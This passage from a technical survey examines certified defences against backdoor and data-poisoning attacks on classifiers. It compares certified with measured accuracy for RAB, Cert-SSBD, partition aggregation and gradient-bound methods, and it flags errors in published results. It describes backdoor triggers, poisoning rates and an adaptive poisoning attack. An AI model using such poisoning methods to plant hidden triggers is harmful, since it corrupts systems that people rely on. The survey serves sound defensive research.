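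Certified and measured accuracy agree better when the defence itself changes. Weber and colleagues repeated the main experiment without the stored noise on the test images, which made the individual models less accurate. Both accuracies fell in all nine comparisons. On MNIST with the one-pixel trigger, for example, certified accuracy fell from 23.5% to 12.7% and measured accuracy from 41.2% to 27.0%. These certificates seem most reliable for comparing two versions of one method on the same data with the same budget.

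Changing the size of the attack has the opposite effect. Weber and colleagues also planted a four-by-four-pixel patch in 20% of the training images, with a strength of 4.0 on MNIST and about 6.9 on the colour images. Certified accuracy was 0% on all three datasets, as the formula predicts for such a strong trigger. But measured accuracy was 42.3% on MNIST and 46.4% on ImageNette, about the same as or higher than for the faint one-pixel trigger, and it fell clearly only on CIFAR-10, to 27.2%. The figures for the two triggers are not strictly comparable, because the undefended model was fooled by a different set of images in each case, but RAB still resisted the patch on a substantial share of images even though it could certify none.

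### Why other defences do not set an upper limit

Weber and colleagues also ran six defences without certificates. Five of them remove suspicious training images before training a new model. Activation Clustering, for example, groups the images by the activity they cause inside the network, and Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class. The sixth, Mixup, trains the model on blends of several images.

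In the main experiment, the other defences' measured accuracy was below RAB's certified accuracy in 15 of 54 comparisons, six on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10, although the paper calls measured accuracy an upper bound. Spectral Signatures, which looks for statistical outliers in the network's internal representation of the images, had a measured accuracy of 3.4% on MNIST with the one-pixel trigger, while RAB's certified accuracy was 23.5%.

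The all-to-all attack produced 22 such cases out of 54. Most of the rival defences assume that a backdoored model reacts to the trigger alone, but in this attack the attacker's target class also depends on what the picture shows. On MNIST, the measured accuracy of all six rival defences was below RAB's certified accuracy for both the four-pixel and the blended trigger. With nearest-neighbour models on Spambase, the four defences that Weber and colleagues could run each classified at most 11.2% of the triggered emails correctly, while RAB certified at least 33.3%.

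These results are consistent with the inequality between certified and measured accuracy, which applies only within one defended model. They are good evidence for certification because they show that one defense's guaranteed minimum accuracy can be higher than the accuracy a rival defense achieves in practice.

Whether the gap is "reasonably small", as Weber and colleagues put it, also depends on the comparison. The difference between RAB's certified accuracy and the best rival defense's measured accuracy was 6 to 8 points on CIFAR-10, but 40 to 56 points on MNIST and 54 to 58 points on ImageNette. Better proofs for RAB alone could not close the larger gaps. On MNIST with the one-pixel trigger, Neural Cleanse classified 76.2% of the scored images correctly and RAB 41.2%, so RAB's certified accuracy on those images could not exceed 41.2% even with a perfect proof.

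## Whether the two numbers measure the same thing

The gap between the certified bound and the measured accuracy is meaningful only if the certificate covers every attack within a budget and the accuracy was measured under one of those attacks. Several published comparisons fail one of these conditions, which is easy to miss because the column headings look the same.

### Which changes the certificate covers

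Weber and colleagues' certificate compares the poisoned training set with one that lacks the attacker's patterns but keeps the changed labels. The test image carries the trigger in both cases.

Suppose an attacker takes six images of a 7 from a training set of 60, lights a corner pixel in each and changes their labels to "1". The certificate compares this training set with one where those pixels are dark but the six labels are still "1". For a new image of a 7 with the trigger, it proves that the lit pixels in the training images did not change the model's prediction. If the six wrong labels alone make the model classify this image as a "1", the certificate holds even though the prediction is wrong.

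Weber and colleagues acknowledge that changed labels can still do damage, and they leave to future work a certificate that covers both patterns and labels. They also write that a certified prediction is the one that training on the clean data would have produced. This claim does not follow from their formula for a dirty-label attack, because clean data would have the correct labels.

A trigger can sometimes fool even a model trained on clean data, as in an evasion attack. The certificate ignores this effect because it compares models trained with and without the poisoned data on the same triggered test image. The general theorem behind RAB could cover the effect if the defender also added random noise to the test image. The trigger on the test image would then count as one more poisoned training image. With six poisoned images and a trigger strength of 0.1, this would raise the total distance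 only from 0.24 to 0.26. The published certificates instead use the noise pattern stored with each model, so they don't cover changes to the test image.

Zhang and colleagues compare the full attack, with a triggered image and a poisoned training set, to the case where both are clean. Their certificate also covers changed labels. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* also defines robustness over the image and the training set jointly, and lists RAB among the methods that do not.

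The experiments include all three kinds of change, so RAB's measured accuracy reflects the damage from all of them. Its certified accuracy partly does too, since it excludes every image that the vote got wrong. But this exclusion accounts only for the labels and trigger that the experimenters chose. Another choice could do more damage, and the certificate doesn't limit how much. RAB's certified accuracy of 23.5% on MNIST is therefore not a minimum for all backdoor attacks with a trigger of strength 0.1.

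### Whether the certificate starts from clean or poisoned data

A certificate's radius extends from a starting point. Zhang and colleagues prove one theorem for each of the two possible starting points.

If the defender trains on clean data and computes a radius of ten, no attack that inserts or deletes up to ten training examples can change the prediction. The inequality between certified, worst-case and measured accuracy requires a certificate of this kind.

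In practice a defender has only the data at hand, which may already be poisoned. If the radius computed from that data is ten, and the attacker made at most ten changes, then the clean data lie within the radius and would have produced the same prediction. For someone using the model, this is the useful guarantee. It does not extend to a different attack of the same size. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two poisoned training sets is at most the sum of their distances from the clean one:

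distance(first attack, second attack) ≤ distance(first attack, clean) + distance(clean, second attack) ≤ 10 + 10 = 20

The two attackers reach the limit of 20 when each inserts ten images and they have none in common, because turning one poisoned set into the other then takes ten deletions and ten insertions. The same doubling applies to the test image, where two one-pixel triggers in different places differ in two pixels.

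A vote among 100 models shows how this can go wrong. On clean data, 57 models correctly classify a test image as "7" and 43 say "1". An attacker inserts ten images but moves four votes towards the right answer, making the count 61 to 39. Ten more changes could reduce this to 51 to 49 at worst, so the radius is ten and the image counts towards certified accuracy at a budget of ten. A stronger attacker who starts from the clean data and switches ten votes makes the count 47 to 53, so the majority answer becomes "1". The certificate is valid for ten further changes to the poisoned data, but it doesn't cover every attack of that size on the clean data. To rule out all of those attacks from the poisoned data, the defender would need a radius of 20.

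RAB computes both its certificates and its certified accuracy from the poisoned data. Weber and colleagues compute certified and measured accuracy from the same votes and count only correct predictions as certified, so certified accuracy cannot exceed measured accuracy, even if the attack is far outside the budget or the proof contains a mistake. RAB's lower certified accuracy in every row of the published results is therefore no evidence that the certificates are correct. A real test would be to train a second set of models on the same images and labels with the patterns removed, and see whether any certified prediction changes.

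When certificates are computed from clean data, a stronger attack narrows the gap between certified and measured accuracy, because certified accuracy stays fixed while measured accuracy falls towards it. With RAB, a new attack changes the poisoned data, and therefore the votes and the certified accuracy. Both numbers can fall together and leave the gap as wide as before.

Zhang and colleagues compute certified accuracy on clean data when they compare their method with earlier certificates, but they use poisoned data when they test it against actual attacks.

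### What "empirical" accuracy means

*Cert-SSBD* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on RAB, which adds noise of the same strength to every image, although some images lie close to the boundary between two classes and others far from it. Cert-SSBD searches for the noise level that gives each image the largest certified radius. Otherwise the method is much like RAB and uses the same number of voting models for each dataset.

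The paper reports an "empirical robust accuracy" and a "certified robust accuracy" for both methods. Qiao and colleagues define the empirical figure as accuracy on clean images, while the certified figure is for triggered images. The empirical figure is therefore not an upper bound on the certified one, although they call it one. It would be if the certificate started from the clean image, because a certified image would then have to be classified correctly without the trigger.

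The published figures do not quite fit the definition either. Plain accuracy is a single number, but the empirical figure falls as the radius grows. It seems to be a second certified accuracy, computed on clean test images instead of triggered ones. If so, neither column contains accuracy measured under attack.

The MNIST results for attacks with one target class include the three triggers that Weber and colleagues used and three well-known ones. Among the well-known ones, BadNets puts a fixed patch in the bottom right corner, WaNet warps the image slightly, and SIG adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image. All figures are percentages.

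| Trigger | Method | "Empirical", radius 0 | "Empirical", radius 1.5 | Certified, radius 0 | Certified, radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | RAB | 100 | 55.79 | 46.37 | 42.51 |
| One pixel | Cert-SSBD | 99.95 | 86.53 | 46.29 | 45.20 |
| Four pixels | RAB | 99.95 | 56.12 | 46.34 | 41.23 |
| Four pixels | Cert-SSBD | 99.95 | 81.94 | 46.29 | 45.67 |
| Blended | RAB | 100 | 42.03 | 46.34 | 42.46 |
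| Blended | Cert-SSBD | 99.95 | 72.15 | 46.34 | 45.63 |
| BadNets | RAB | 99.95 | 74.80 | 99.95 | 0 |
| BadNets | Cert-SSBD | 100 | 99.15 | 99.95 | 96.88 |
| WaNet | RAB | 100 | 0 | 91.96 | 39.72 |
| WaNet | Cert-SSBD | 100 | 78.16 | 46.29 | 43.22 |
| SIG | RAB | 99.95 | 0 | 99.95 | 90.26 |
| SIG | Cert-SSBD | 99.95 | 96.97 | 99.95 | 96.64 |

In three of the RAB rows, the certified figure at radius 1.5 is higher than the empirical one. For the blended trigger, the difference is under half a point, which is unremarkable for two different sets of inputs. For SIG, the certified figure is 90.26% and the empirical one is 0%, which looks like an error. The same row gives an average radius of 1.54 for clean images, which is impossible if no clean image reaches a radius of 1.5. The WaNet row has the same problem, with an average radius of 1.49 when its accuracies allow at most about 1.37.

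Cert-SSBD also has a few cases where the certified figure exceeds the empirical one. With the blended trigger on ImageNette at radius 1.5, for example, the certified figure is 6.74% and the empirical figure is 5.76%. None of these reversals disproves a certificate, because the empirical figure, though called an "upper bound", does not bound the certified one.

#### A substitute for the missing measurement

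The certified figure at radius 0 comes closest to measured accuracy under attack. It counts every triggered image that the vote classified correctly with a lead large enough to rule out chance. On CIFAR-10 with the one-pixel trigger, Cert-SSBD scored 52.65% at radius 0 and 41.60% at radius 0.25, a gap of about 11 points. The gap would be 30 points if measured from the empirical figure at the same radius, 71.90%, and 45 points if measured from accuracy on clean images, 86.55%, as the definition suggests.

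Read this way, the MNIST results are much less reassuring than they first appear. The certified figure is close to 46.3% at radius 0 for trigger after trigger. MNIST's test set has 980 zeros and 1,135 ones, which makes 2,115 images, and 46.34% of those are zeros. The 99.95% that recurs in the table is 2,114 out of 2,115. It seems that Qiao and colleagues tested only on zeros and ones, and the attacker's target class was "0". A model would score 46.3% if it classified every triggered image as a zero. The attack would then have succeeded on practically all the ones, and the certified images would be zeros, on which the attacker had nothing to gain.

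RAB's results for the all-to-all attack support this reading. With two classes, that attack turns zeros into ones and ones into zeros, so no image is already in its target class. RAB's certified figure for the one-pixel trigger at radius 0 drops to 0.19%, or four images. Cert-SSBD's is again 46.34%, which would mean that it protected the zeros but not the ones. The CIFAR-10 results probably come from two classes too. Most of the percentages are multiples of 0.05, as they would be for 2,000 test images, and Zhang and colleagues describe a two-class subset of that size taken from Weber and colleagues.

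The size of the attack could explain why it worked. The paper gives a trigger strength of 0.1 and a poisoning rate of 10% for MNIST. If that means 10% of all the zeros and ones in the training set, the attacker changed about 1,270 images, and the combined strength of the patterns was about 3.6. The largest radius with a nonzero figure above is 1.75. In that case, the certificates would cover only much smaller attacks than the one in the experiment.

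Qiao and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, which poisons the training images most similar to vulnerable test images. With the one-pixel trigger, the certified figure at radius 0 was 46.29% under the ordinary attack and 90.00% under the adaptive one. They take this as a sign of robustness, but if the figure is a proxy for accuracy under attack, the increase means the adaptive attack was much weaker.

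#### The best noise level for each figure

In each row, Qiao and colleagues report the best result at each radius over several noise levels, four for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNette. A row can therefore combine results from several models. Suppose a model with weak noise certifies 90% of images at a small radius and none at a large one, while a model with strong noise certifies 60% at the small radius and 50% at the large one. The row would contain 90% and 50%, though neither model achieves both. A defender has to choose one noise level before knowing how strong the attack is.

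The WaNet results for RAB seem to be an example. Certified accuracy drops from 91.96% at radius 0 to 46.24% at 0.25, then hardly changes up to 1.25. One noise level probably stopped the attack but gave tiny radii, while another failed to stop it but gave large radii for images of zeros. The practice also makes columns harder to compare, because the best noise level for clean images may differ from the best one for triggered images. Even two figures for the same trigger and radius may therefore come from different models.

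RAB's reported certified accuracy for the four-pixel trigger on MNIST rises from 46.10% at radius 0.5 to 46.72% at 0.75. Taking the best value cannot explain this increase, because neither certified accuracy nor the best of several certified accuracies can rise with the radius.

Cert-SSBD's theorem also assumes that the training images receive the same level of noise as the test image. In practice, the procedure trains the models with noise levels chosen for the training images, and only then gives each test image its own level. The radius is proportional to the test image's level, but only the training noise can hide the attacker's patterns in the training set. For one of the paper's example images, the level rose from 0.25 to 0.311, which makes the radius about a quarter longer for the same votes without adding any noise to the training data. Part of Cert-SSBD's advantage over RAB at large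 radii may therefore be unproven.

### How to score an abstention

When a defence abstains on inputs that it cannot certify, the gap depends heavily on how the experimenters score the abstentions. Take 100 triggered images. The model classifies 55 correctly with a certificate and 25 correctly without one. It gets 5 wrong with a certificate and 15 wrong without one. Certified accuracy is 55% in any case, but measured accuracy could be any of four figures:

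| Treatment of the 40 images without a certificate | Measured accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers anyway | 80% | 25 |
| The model abstains, and this counts as an error | 55% | 0 |
| The model abstains, and the image drops out of the total | 92% | 37 |
| The model abstains, and this counts as a safe outcome | 95% | 40 |

The top row is the right comparison for a certificate because it shows how often the model's vote was right. Counting an abstention as an error removes the gap, as it would with RAB's published procedure. The last treatment subtracts the share of wrong answers from 100%.

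In a malware experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker poisoned 0.1% of the training data and changed three features of each malicious program. The defence classified 29.46% of these programs correctly and abstained on most of the others. When the same defence had to answer every time, its accuracy was 74.53%. The 45-point difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. The forced answers were right for about two-thirds of the programs on which the defence had abstained. Forcing answers also raised the share of wrong answers from 2.19% to 25.47%, so the abstentions did prevent errors.

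Zhang and colleagues' 2.19% attack success rate appears to include programs that the model would have misclassified even without the trigger. By their definition, the rate counts only inputs with a sufficient radius on which the trigger turns a correct answer into a wrong one. A sound certificate rules this out for any attack within the budget, so the rate should be zero. But their accuracy, attack success and abstention rates add up to 100%, which leaves no separate category for programs the model would have misclassified anyway. A certified prediction can be wrong on such programs without any flaw in the proof.

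### How to count the budget

The remaining mismatch is in how papers count changes. Zhang and colleagues, like Levine and Feizi, count an overwritten example as two changes. They therefore require a radius of 120 when they report certified accuracy for an attacker who modifies 60 images, or 0.1% of the MNIST training set. The partition-aggregation certificate in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* counts an overwritten example as one change, so the same radius can mean different attack budgets in the two papers.

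Mixing up the units can change the gap a lot. Suppose a defence classifies 800 of 1,000 triggered images correctly when the attacker overwrites 60 training images, and the certificate counts each overwrite as two changes. The matching radius is then 120. Of the test images, 400 have a correct prediction and a radius of at least 120, so the gap is 80% minus 40%, or 40 points. Using a radius of 60 by mistake raises the count to 550 and shrinks the gap to 25 points, but that radius covers only 30 overwrites.

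The opposite error is also possible. Gu and colleagues' attack on MNIST adds poisoned copies and keeps the originals, so 60 poisoned images count as 60 insertions. Requiring a radius of 120 for that attack would make the proof look 15 points looser than it is.

The table lists the mismatches and the direction in which each one biases the comparison.

| Mismatch | Where it occurs | Bias |
|---|---|---|
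| Readers apply a certificate for planted patterns to changed labels and to the trigger's own effect on the test image | RAB, Cert-SSBD | Certified accuracy looks too high and the gap too small |
| Readers apply a certificate that starts from one poisoned training set to all attacks of the same size | RAB, Cert-SSBD | Certified accuracy can be too high, especially if the attack was weak, which makes the gap too small |
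| Accuracy on clean images replaces accuracy under attack | Cert-SSBD's definition | Measured accuracy is usually too high and the gap too large |
| Certified accuracy on clean images replaces accuracy under attack | Cert-SSBD's results | Either direction, and the gap can fall below zero |
| Each figure comes from the best noise level for that figure | Cert-SSBD's results | Both accuracies are too high for any single model, and the gap can move either way |
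| The test set includes images already in the attacker's target class | Apparently Cert-SSBD's results | Both accuracies are too high, and the gap is usually too small |
| An abstention counts as an error | Zhang and colleagues' accuracy under attack | Measured accuracy is too low, and the gap shrinks to zero |
| An abstention counts as safe or drops out of the total | Any accuracy inferred from the attack success rate of a defence that abstains | Measured accuracy is too high and the gap too large |
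| An overwritten example counts as one change when the proof counts two | Comparisons between papers with different units | Certified accuracy is too high and the gap too small |
| An inserted example counts as two changes when the proof counts one | Comparisons that double the budget for every attack | Certified accuracy is too low and the gap too large |

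## How much of the gap comes from loose proofs

A proof is loose when it certifies fewer images than the defence would still classify correctly under the most damaging attack within the budget. To measure this, researchers have to analyse the same trained models again, with a tighter proof or an exact search for the worst attack. A new defence with higher certified accuracy is weaker evidence that the earlier proof was loose, because it uses different models, whose worst-case accuracy may also be higher.

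Second analyses of this kind, done for small models and for poisoning without triggers, show that a proof can certify much less robustness than a model has, and where that shortfall arises. The size of the shortfall is still unknown for large image classifiers with backdoors.

### Two meanings of "tight"

A tight certificate usually means one that nobody could strengthen using the same information. Weber and colleagues' radius for RAB is tight in this sense because, for any trigger slightly stronger than the radius covers, there is a hypothetical classifier with the same vote shares whose answer would change.

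That classifier is an extreme case. It divides the space of noisy training sets with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the attack shifts them. Models trained on sets from one side classify the test image as a "7", and those from the other side classify it as a "1". The attack's whole shift therefore goes toward changing the prediction. Real training may respond much less to a faint pixel in six images. If so, the true radius is larger than the certified one.

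RAB's theorem does not show that its certificate is tight in a stricter sense, which requires that some attack just beyond the radius change the prediction of the models the defender actually trained.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) also call their certified accuracy tight in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*. They study bagging, in which many models train on subsets of the data and then vote. Partition aggregation is a special case in which the subsets do not overlap. The proof assumes that an attacker who changes one example in a subset fully controls the model trained on that subset. Nobody can prove a stronger guarantee from the subsets and votes alone. But one bad example among 600 training images rarely changes a model's answer on every test image.

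This assumption could account for much of the gap. In the earlier example, 100 models vote 70 to 30, and the certified radius is 19 insertions. If the attacker needed five inserted images to switch each model's vote, 99 insertions would be harmless. The certified radius would still be 19, and the certificate would still be tight in the usual sense.

### The ceiling set by a finite vote

Randomized smoothing estimates the vote shares from a limited number of models, and even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt. If the leading class has a true share p, then n models all vote for it with probability pⁿ. The proven share is the value of p at which this probability equals the permitted error rate:

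pA = (error rate)^(1/n)

With 1,000 models and an error rate of 0.001, pA is at most 0.9931, so Φ⁻¹(pA) cannot exceed 2.46. The table shows the effect of this limit for a trigger of strength 0.1 at RAB's noise level on MNIST, σ = 0.5, if all other votes go to the runner-up.

| Models in the vote | Largest provable share | Largest Φ⁻¹(pA) | Most poisoned images a certificate can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
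| 200 | 96.6% | 1.83 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46 | 151 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20 | 255 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81 | 363 |

A hundred times as many models, from 1,000 to 100,000, raise the limit on poisoned images by a factor of only 2.4.

The ceiling explains why plots of certified accuracy often end in a sudden drop to zero. All images with a unanimous vote have the same certified radius, however robust they are, and no image can be certified beyond it. The drop would occur at the same radius for a perfectly robust model, so it is not evidence that the defence fails there.

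Sampling has less effect when the required share is well below the ceiling. In the MNIST example with six poisoned images, proving the required share of 69% took about 735 of 1,000 votes, so sampling affects only images on which the leader's true share is between about 69% and 74%. The range is wider for ImageNette, because with 200 models, proving a share of 87% takes about 188 votes, or 94%.

Certified accuracy was 0% for Weber and colleagues' larger patch, and no practical number of voting models would have raised it. With a trigger of strength 4.0 in even a single training image, Φ⁻¹(pA) would have to reach 8, and proving that would take a unanimous vote of about 10¹⁶ models.

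Partition aggregation has no sampling error, because it counts the votes of a fixed set of models. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compares it with methods that train models on random subsets. On CIFAR-10, partition aggregation certified more than 46% of test images against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20. The random methods certified less than 40% and less than 25%, respectively, with an error rate of 0.1%. These figures do not isolate the effect of sampling, because the models differ and the random methods cover a somewhat broader threat model.

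### Certifying each image separately

Certified accuracy usually comes from a separate calculation for each test image, which assumes the attacker can choose the worst poisoned training set for that image. A real attacker has to choose one training set for all the test images, and a set that causes an error on one image may not cause an error on another.

A small example shows the effect. Five models vote on three test images, and the attacker can take over one model.

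| Test image | Models that vote correctly | Models that vote wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| C | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Every image has a majority of one vote, so an attacker who takes over the right model can change any one of the three predictions. Certifying each image separately therefore gives a certified accuracy of 0%. But no single model is in the correct majority for all three images. Taking over model 3 could change the predictions for A and B, and taking over model 4 could change those for B and C. At least one prediction always stays correct, so the attacker cannot push accuracy below 33%.

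Chen and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. They give each training example a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker changes it, and limit the number of changes to the budget. A solver then searches for the set of changes that overturns the most correct predictions at once. The collective certified accuracy is the number of correct predictions that remain, divided by the size of the test set.

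The time this calculation needs can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, so Chen and colleagues divide the test images into small groups, find the worst attack on each group and add up the damage. The result is still a valid guarantee, but it again assumes that the attacker can choose a different training set for each group. With groups of one image, this is the usual certificate. Larger groups give a tighter bound but take longer.

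Collective certificates can reportedly be much stronger than separate ones. Because both can be computed for the same trained models, any improvement comes from removing looseness in the separate calculation. But a collective certificate guarantees only how many predictions survive, not which ones, so a user who needs to rely on one particular answer still needs a separate certificate.

Collective certificates also assume that one changed example gives the attacker full control of any model trained on it. Chen and colleagues show that this limits how many changes any form of bagging can certify against, because no guarantee is possible once the attacker can reach more than half of the models. This takes 51 insertions if each training example belongs to one of 100 subsets, but 11 may be enough if examples belong to up to five subsets each. Certified accuracy is then zero, even if a real attacker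 could do little with those 11 examples.

Joint certificates also exist for nearest-neighbour models, including one Chen and colleagues mention for a classifier that takes a vote among all training examples within a fixed distance of the input. The certificate works because a planted example affects only inputs close to it, so it cannot affect two inputs that are far apart. That reasoning does not apply to neural networks, where one training example can influence predictions on very different images.

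#### A finer count of the damage

Wang and colleagues reduce the worst-case damage in another way, called Finite Aggregation. They cut the training data into smaller parts and give each part to several models rather than one. There are more models, but each still sees the same amount of data on average. A poisoned example now reaches a known group of models, and some of them may already be voting for the attacker's class, so their votes cannot do any further damage.

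Suppose 700 of 1,000 models vote "7" and 300 vote "1", and each training example affects ten models. If every such group of ten splits seven to three, one inserted example can switch at most seven votes from "7" to "1", which reduces the lead by 14. The lead of 400 then survives 28 insertions. With 100 models trained on disjoint parts of the data, and the same vote shares, the lead survives 19. In practice the groups are uneven, and the proof assumes that the attacker targets the groups with the most votes for "7", so the gain is smaller.

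In experiments, the share of certified images rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same. These modest gains required training several times as many models. They also come from a different set of models, so they don't isolate how loose the older proof was.

#### One trigger for all images

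Backdoor attackers often also use the same trigger on every image. A certificate that checks each test image separately against all permitted triggers, as Zhang and colleagues' method does, doesn't account for this restriction. For example, if three images are each vulnerable to only one trigger, and that trigger is different for each image, separate checks will count all three as vulnerable. But an attacker with a single trigger can fool only one of them, so the worst-case accuracy is 67%.

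Whether checking each image separately loosens the bound depends on the threat model. It doesn't if the attacker can compute a new trigger for each image. But if accuracy was measured with one fixed patch and the certificate allows a different patch for each image, part of the gap comes from that difference.

### Combining noise in training with noise on the test image

A smoothing certificate for a full backdoor attack has to cover random training and a noisy test image together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* does this with tools from differential privacy, a theory of how much a change in the input can alter the output of a random procedure. A procedure satisfies a guarantee with the numbers ε and δ if, for every outcome and every change within the budget,

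probability without the attack ≤ e^ε × probability under attack + δ

Applied to the leading class, this means that its share under attack is at least e^(−ε) × (share without the attack − δ).

One procedure satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs, and some give much stronger guarantees than others. Suppose the leading class has 90% of the vote, and the attack shifts normally distributed noise by one standard deviation. The pair ε = 1, δ = 0.127 guarantees that the class keeps at least 28% of the vote. The pair ε = 0, δ = 0.383 guarantees 52%, and ε = −0.78, δ = 0.620 guarantees 61%. With two classes, a proof must guarantee more than 50%, so it would fail with the first pair but succeed with either of the others. No proof that uses only the noise and the vote shares can guarantee more than 61%.

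The paper therefore uses the whole privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. The profile also makes it possible to combine different sources of randomness. For each outcome, the method takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities with and without the attack. When training noise and test noise are independent, these logarithms add up, and the method can numerically compute the distribution of their sum and derive the profile for the full attack from it.

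#### The formula for partition aggregation

For partition aggregation with noise on the test image, the combined profile has a simple form. Let N be the number of models, R the number of changed training examples and δ_test the profile of the test noise alone:

δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) × δ_test(ε)

The proof treats the vote as a random choice of one model. With probability R/N, the chosen model is one the attacker has reached, and the proof assumes the attacker fully controls its vote. Otherwise, only the noise on the test image matters.

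The formula shows how both parts of a backdoor attack count against the same lead in votes. Suppose 100 models vote on a test image with normally distributed noise added, and one class gets 70% of the vote while a single rival gets the rest. The table gives the strongest trigger the certificate can cover in this case.

| Changed training examples | Largest trigger strength, as a multiple of the noise level |
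|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.15 |
| 19 | 0.03 |

With 20 changed training examples, the proof has no margin left to cover a trigger. Combining the two parts of the proof adds no looseness, but each part assumes a worst case. The first assumes that one changed example gives the attacker control of a model, and the second assumes that the models respond to the trigger as badly as their vote shares allow.

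#### Better accounting and a missing factor

The paper also applies privacy profiles to a training method called DP-SGD. At each step, DP-SGD picks a small random batch of training examples and calculates how each one would change the model. It limits each example's influence by shortening any change that exceeds a fixed length, then sums the changes and adds noise. Earlier certificates for DP-SGD used Rényi accounting, which summarizes the effect of an attack more coarsely than the full profile does and loses precision when the summary is converted back to a vote share.

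In the paper's plots for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the profiles certify more images than Rényi accounting does. Both methods analyse the same training procedure, so the difference comes from looseness in the older Rényi proof. Part of the gain comes from treating additions and deletions separately. For a budget of 100 changes, the profile method checks every mix, from 100 additions to 100 deletions, and takes the worst result, which gives a stronger bound than a single one covering all the mixes.

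The comparison also uncovered an error in the opposite direction. *Enhancing the Antidote*, a 2023 paper by Liu, Cullen and colleagues, derived a certificate for DP-SGD against several poisoned examples. Its proof relied on a theorem that limits the combined influence of the poisoned examples to 1. But DP-SGD only limits the influence of each example to 1, so r poisoned examples in the same batch can have a combined influence of r. The proof accounted for the higher chance that a batch would contain a poisoned example, but not for this larger combined influence.

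The corrected version of the Rényi bound divides the noise level by r, which makes it sound but very cautious. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each training image has about a 0.26% chance of entering a given batch. With ten poisoned images, about one batch in 40 contains at least one, and about one in 3,400 contains two or more. The corrected bound treats every batch that contains a poisoned image as if it contained all ten, while the privacy profile uses the actual probability of each number of poisoned images.

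A narrow gap can result from a faulty proof. Omitting the factor made certified accuracy look higher than the proof justified, which would have brought it closer to any measured accuracy.

### Bounding every step of training

Voting defences change how a model learns, while another group of methods largely keeps the usual training procedure and calculates how much an attacker could change the trained model. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of these methods, Abstract Gradient Training.

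The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The two limits start out equal. For every batch, the method calculates the range of adjustments each training example could cause, given the current limits and the changes the attacker may make. It then widens the limits to allow for the attacker picking the most harmful examples within the budget. After the last batch, the limits contain every model the attacker could have produced. A prediction is safe if all parameter values within the limits give the same answer.

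This method takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but it overestimates the attacker's power in several ways. It computes the worst-case examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set of examples for all of them. It also applies the budget to every batch, so an attacker with a budget of ten examples can in effect poison ten in each batch. Finally, it discards information about how the parameters depend on one another and on their own earlier values.

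If a parameter lies between −1 and 1 and each training step moves it a tenth of the way towards zero, its true range after one step is −0.9 to 0.9. A calculation that treats the old value and the adjustment as unrelated has to allow for an old value of 1 combined with an upward adjustment of 0.1, so it gives a range of −1.1 to 1.1. After 14 steps, the true range is about 0.46 wide and the calculated range is about 7.6 wide.

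#### Where the precision goes

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, measured the effect on a small problem. They trained a ten-parameter classifier in 14 batches on 128 points from Halfmoons, an artificial dataset in which two classes form interlocking crescents. The attacker could flip one label. They compared the original calculation with slower ones that describe training as an optimization problem. The width in the table is the sum of the ranges of all ten parameters.

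| Method | Batches analysed together | Total width | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits for each parameter | 1 | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| Linear approximation | 1 | 311.3 | 66 |
| Linear approximation | 14 | 207.7 | 157 |
| Exact description of training | 1 | 198.5 | 290 |
| Exact description of training | 5 | 52.2 | 54,634 |
| Exact description of training | 14 | 15.3 | 3,240 |

The fastest method gave ranges 22 times as wide as those from an exact description of all 14 batches. Most of the improvement came from analysing all the batches together. Describing each batch exactly, but going back to simple limits before the next one, still left a width of 198.5. Better bounds on single training steps would therefore help little unless the method also keeps track of how each step depends on earlier ones.

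Because there were only 128 possible label flips, Sosnin and colleagues could also retrain the classifier for every one and compare the results with the bounds. Each of the ten parameter bounds was exact, meaning that some flip reached it. The certificate was still slightly loose, because the certified region was smaller than the region that no flip could affect. This happens because the bounds allow every parameter to take its worst value at once, but no single flip produces that combination.

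#### Results on larger problems

In larger experiments, Abstract Gradient Training gave weaker certificates than partition aggregation. For label flips on MNIST, partition aggregation certified more test images at every budget, but it used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training used one model and took a few seconds. Sosnin and colleagues had to compress each image to 32 numbers first, because the method loses much of its precision when there are more than two classes. The method also works better with large batches, which reduce the weight of each poisoned example, and with short training runs, which give the errors fewer steps to grow.

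The 2024 paper includes a backdoor certificate for a model that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. The attacker can change every pixel by up to a small amount, both in the poisoned training images and in the test image. Even without poisoned data, certified accuracy fell below 50% once the permitted change reached 0.009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

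Sosnin and colleagues conclude that the model is highly susceptible to changes in the test image. Low certified accuracy alone does not show this, because the proof could have failed on images whose classification no permitted change can alter. They add that sharper methods for the test image would give stronger guarantees. In this experiment, the part of the proof that deals with the trigger is the first place to look for looseness, since certified accuracy was already low before any poisoning.

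### Exact worst cases for very small models

The exact method that Sosnin and colleagues published in 2026 removes the last source of looseness in the Halfmoons experiment. Its solver searches directly for the most damaging training set instead of bounding the parameters. Because it uses one training set for the whole test set, it also avoids the looseness from certifying each input separately.

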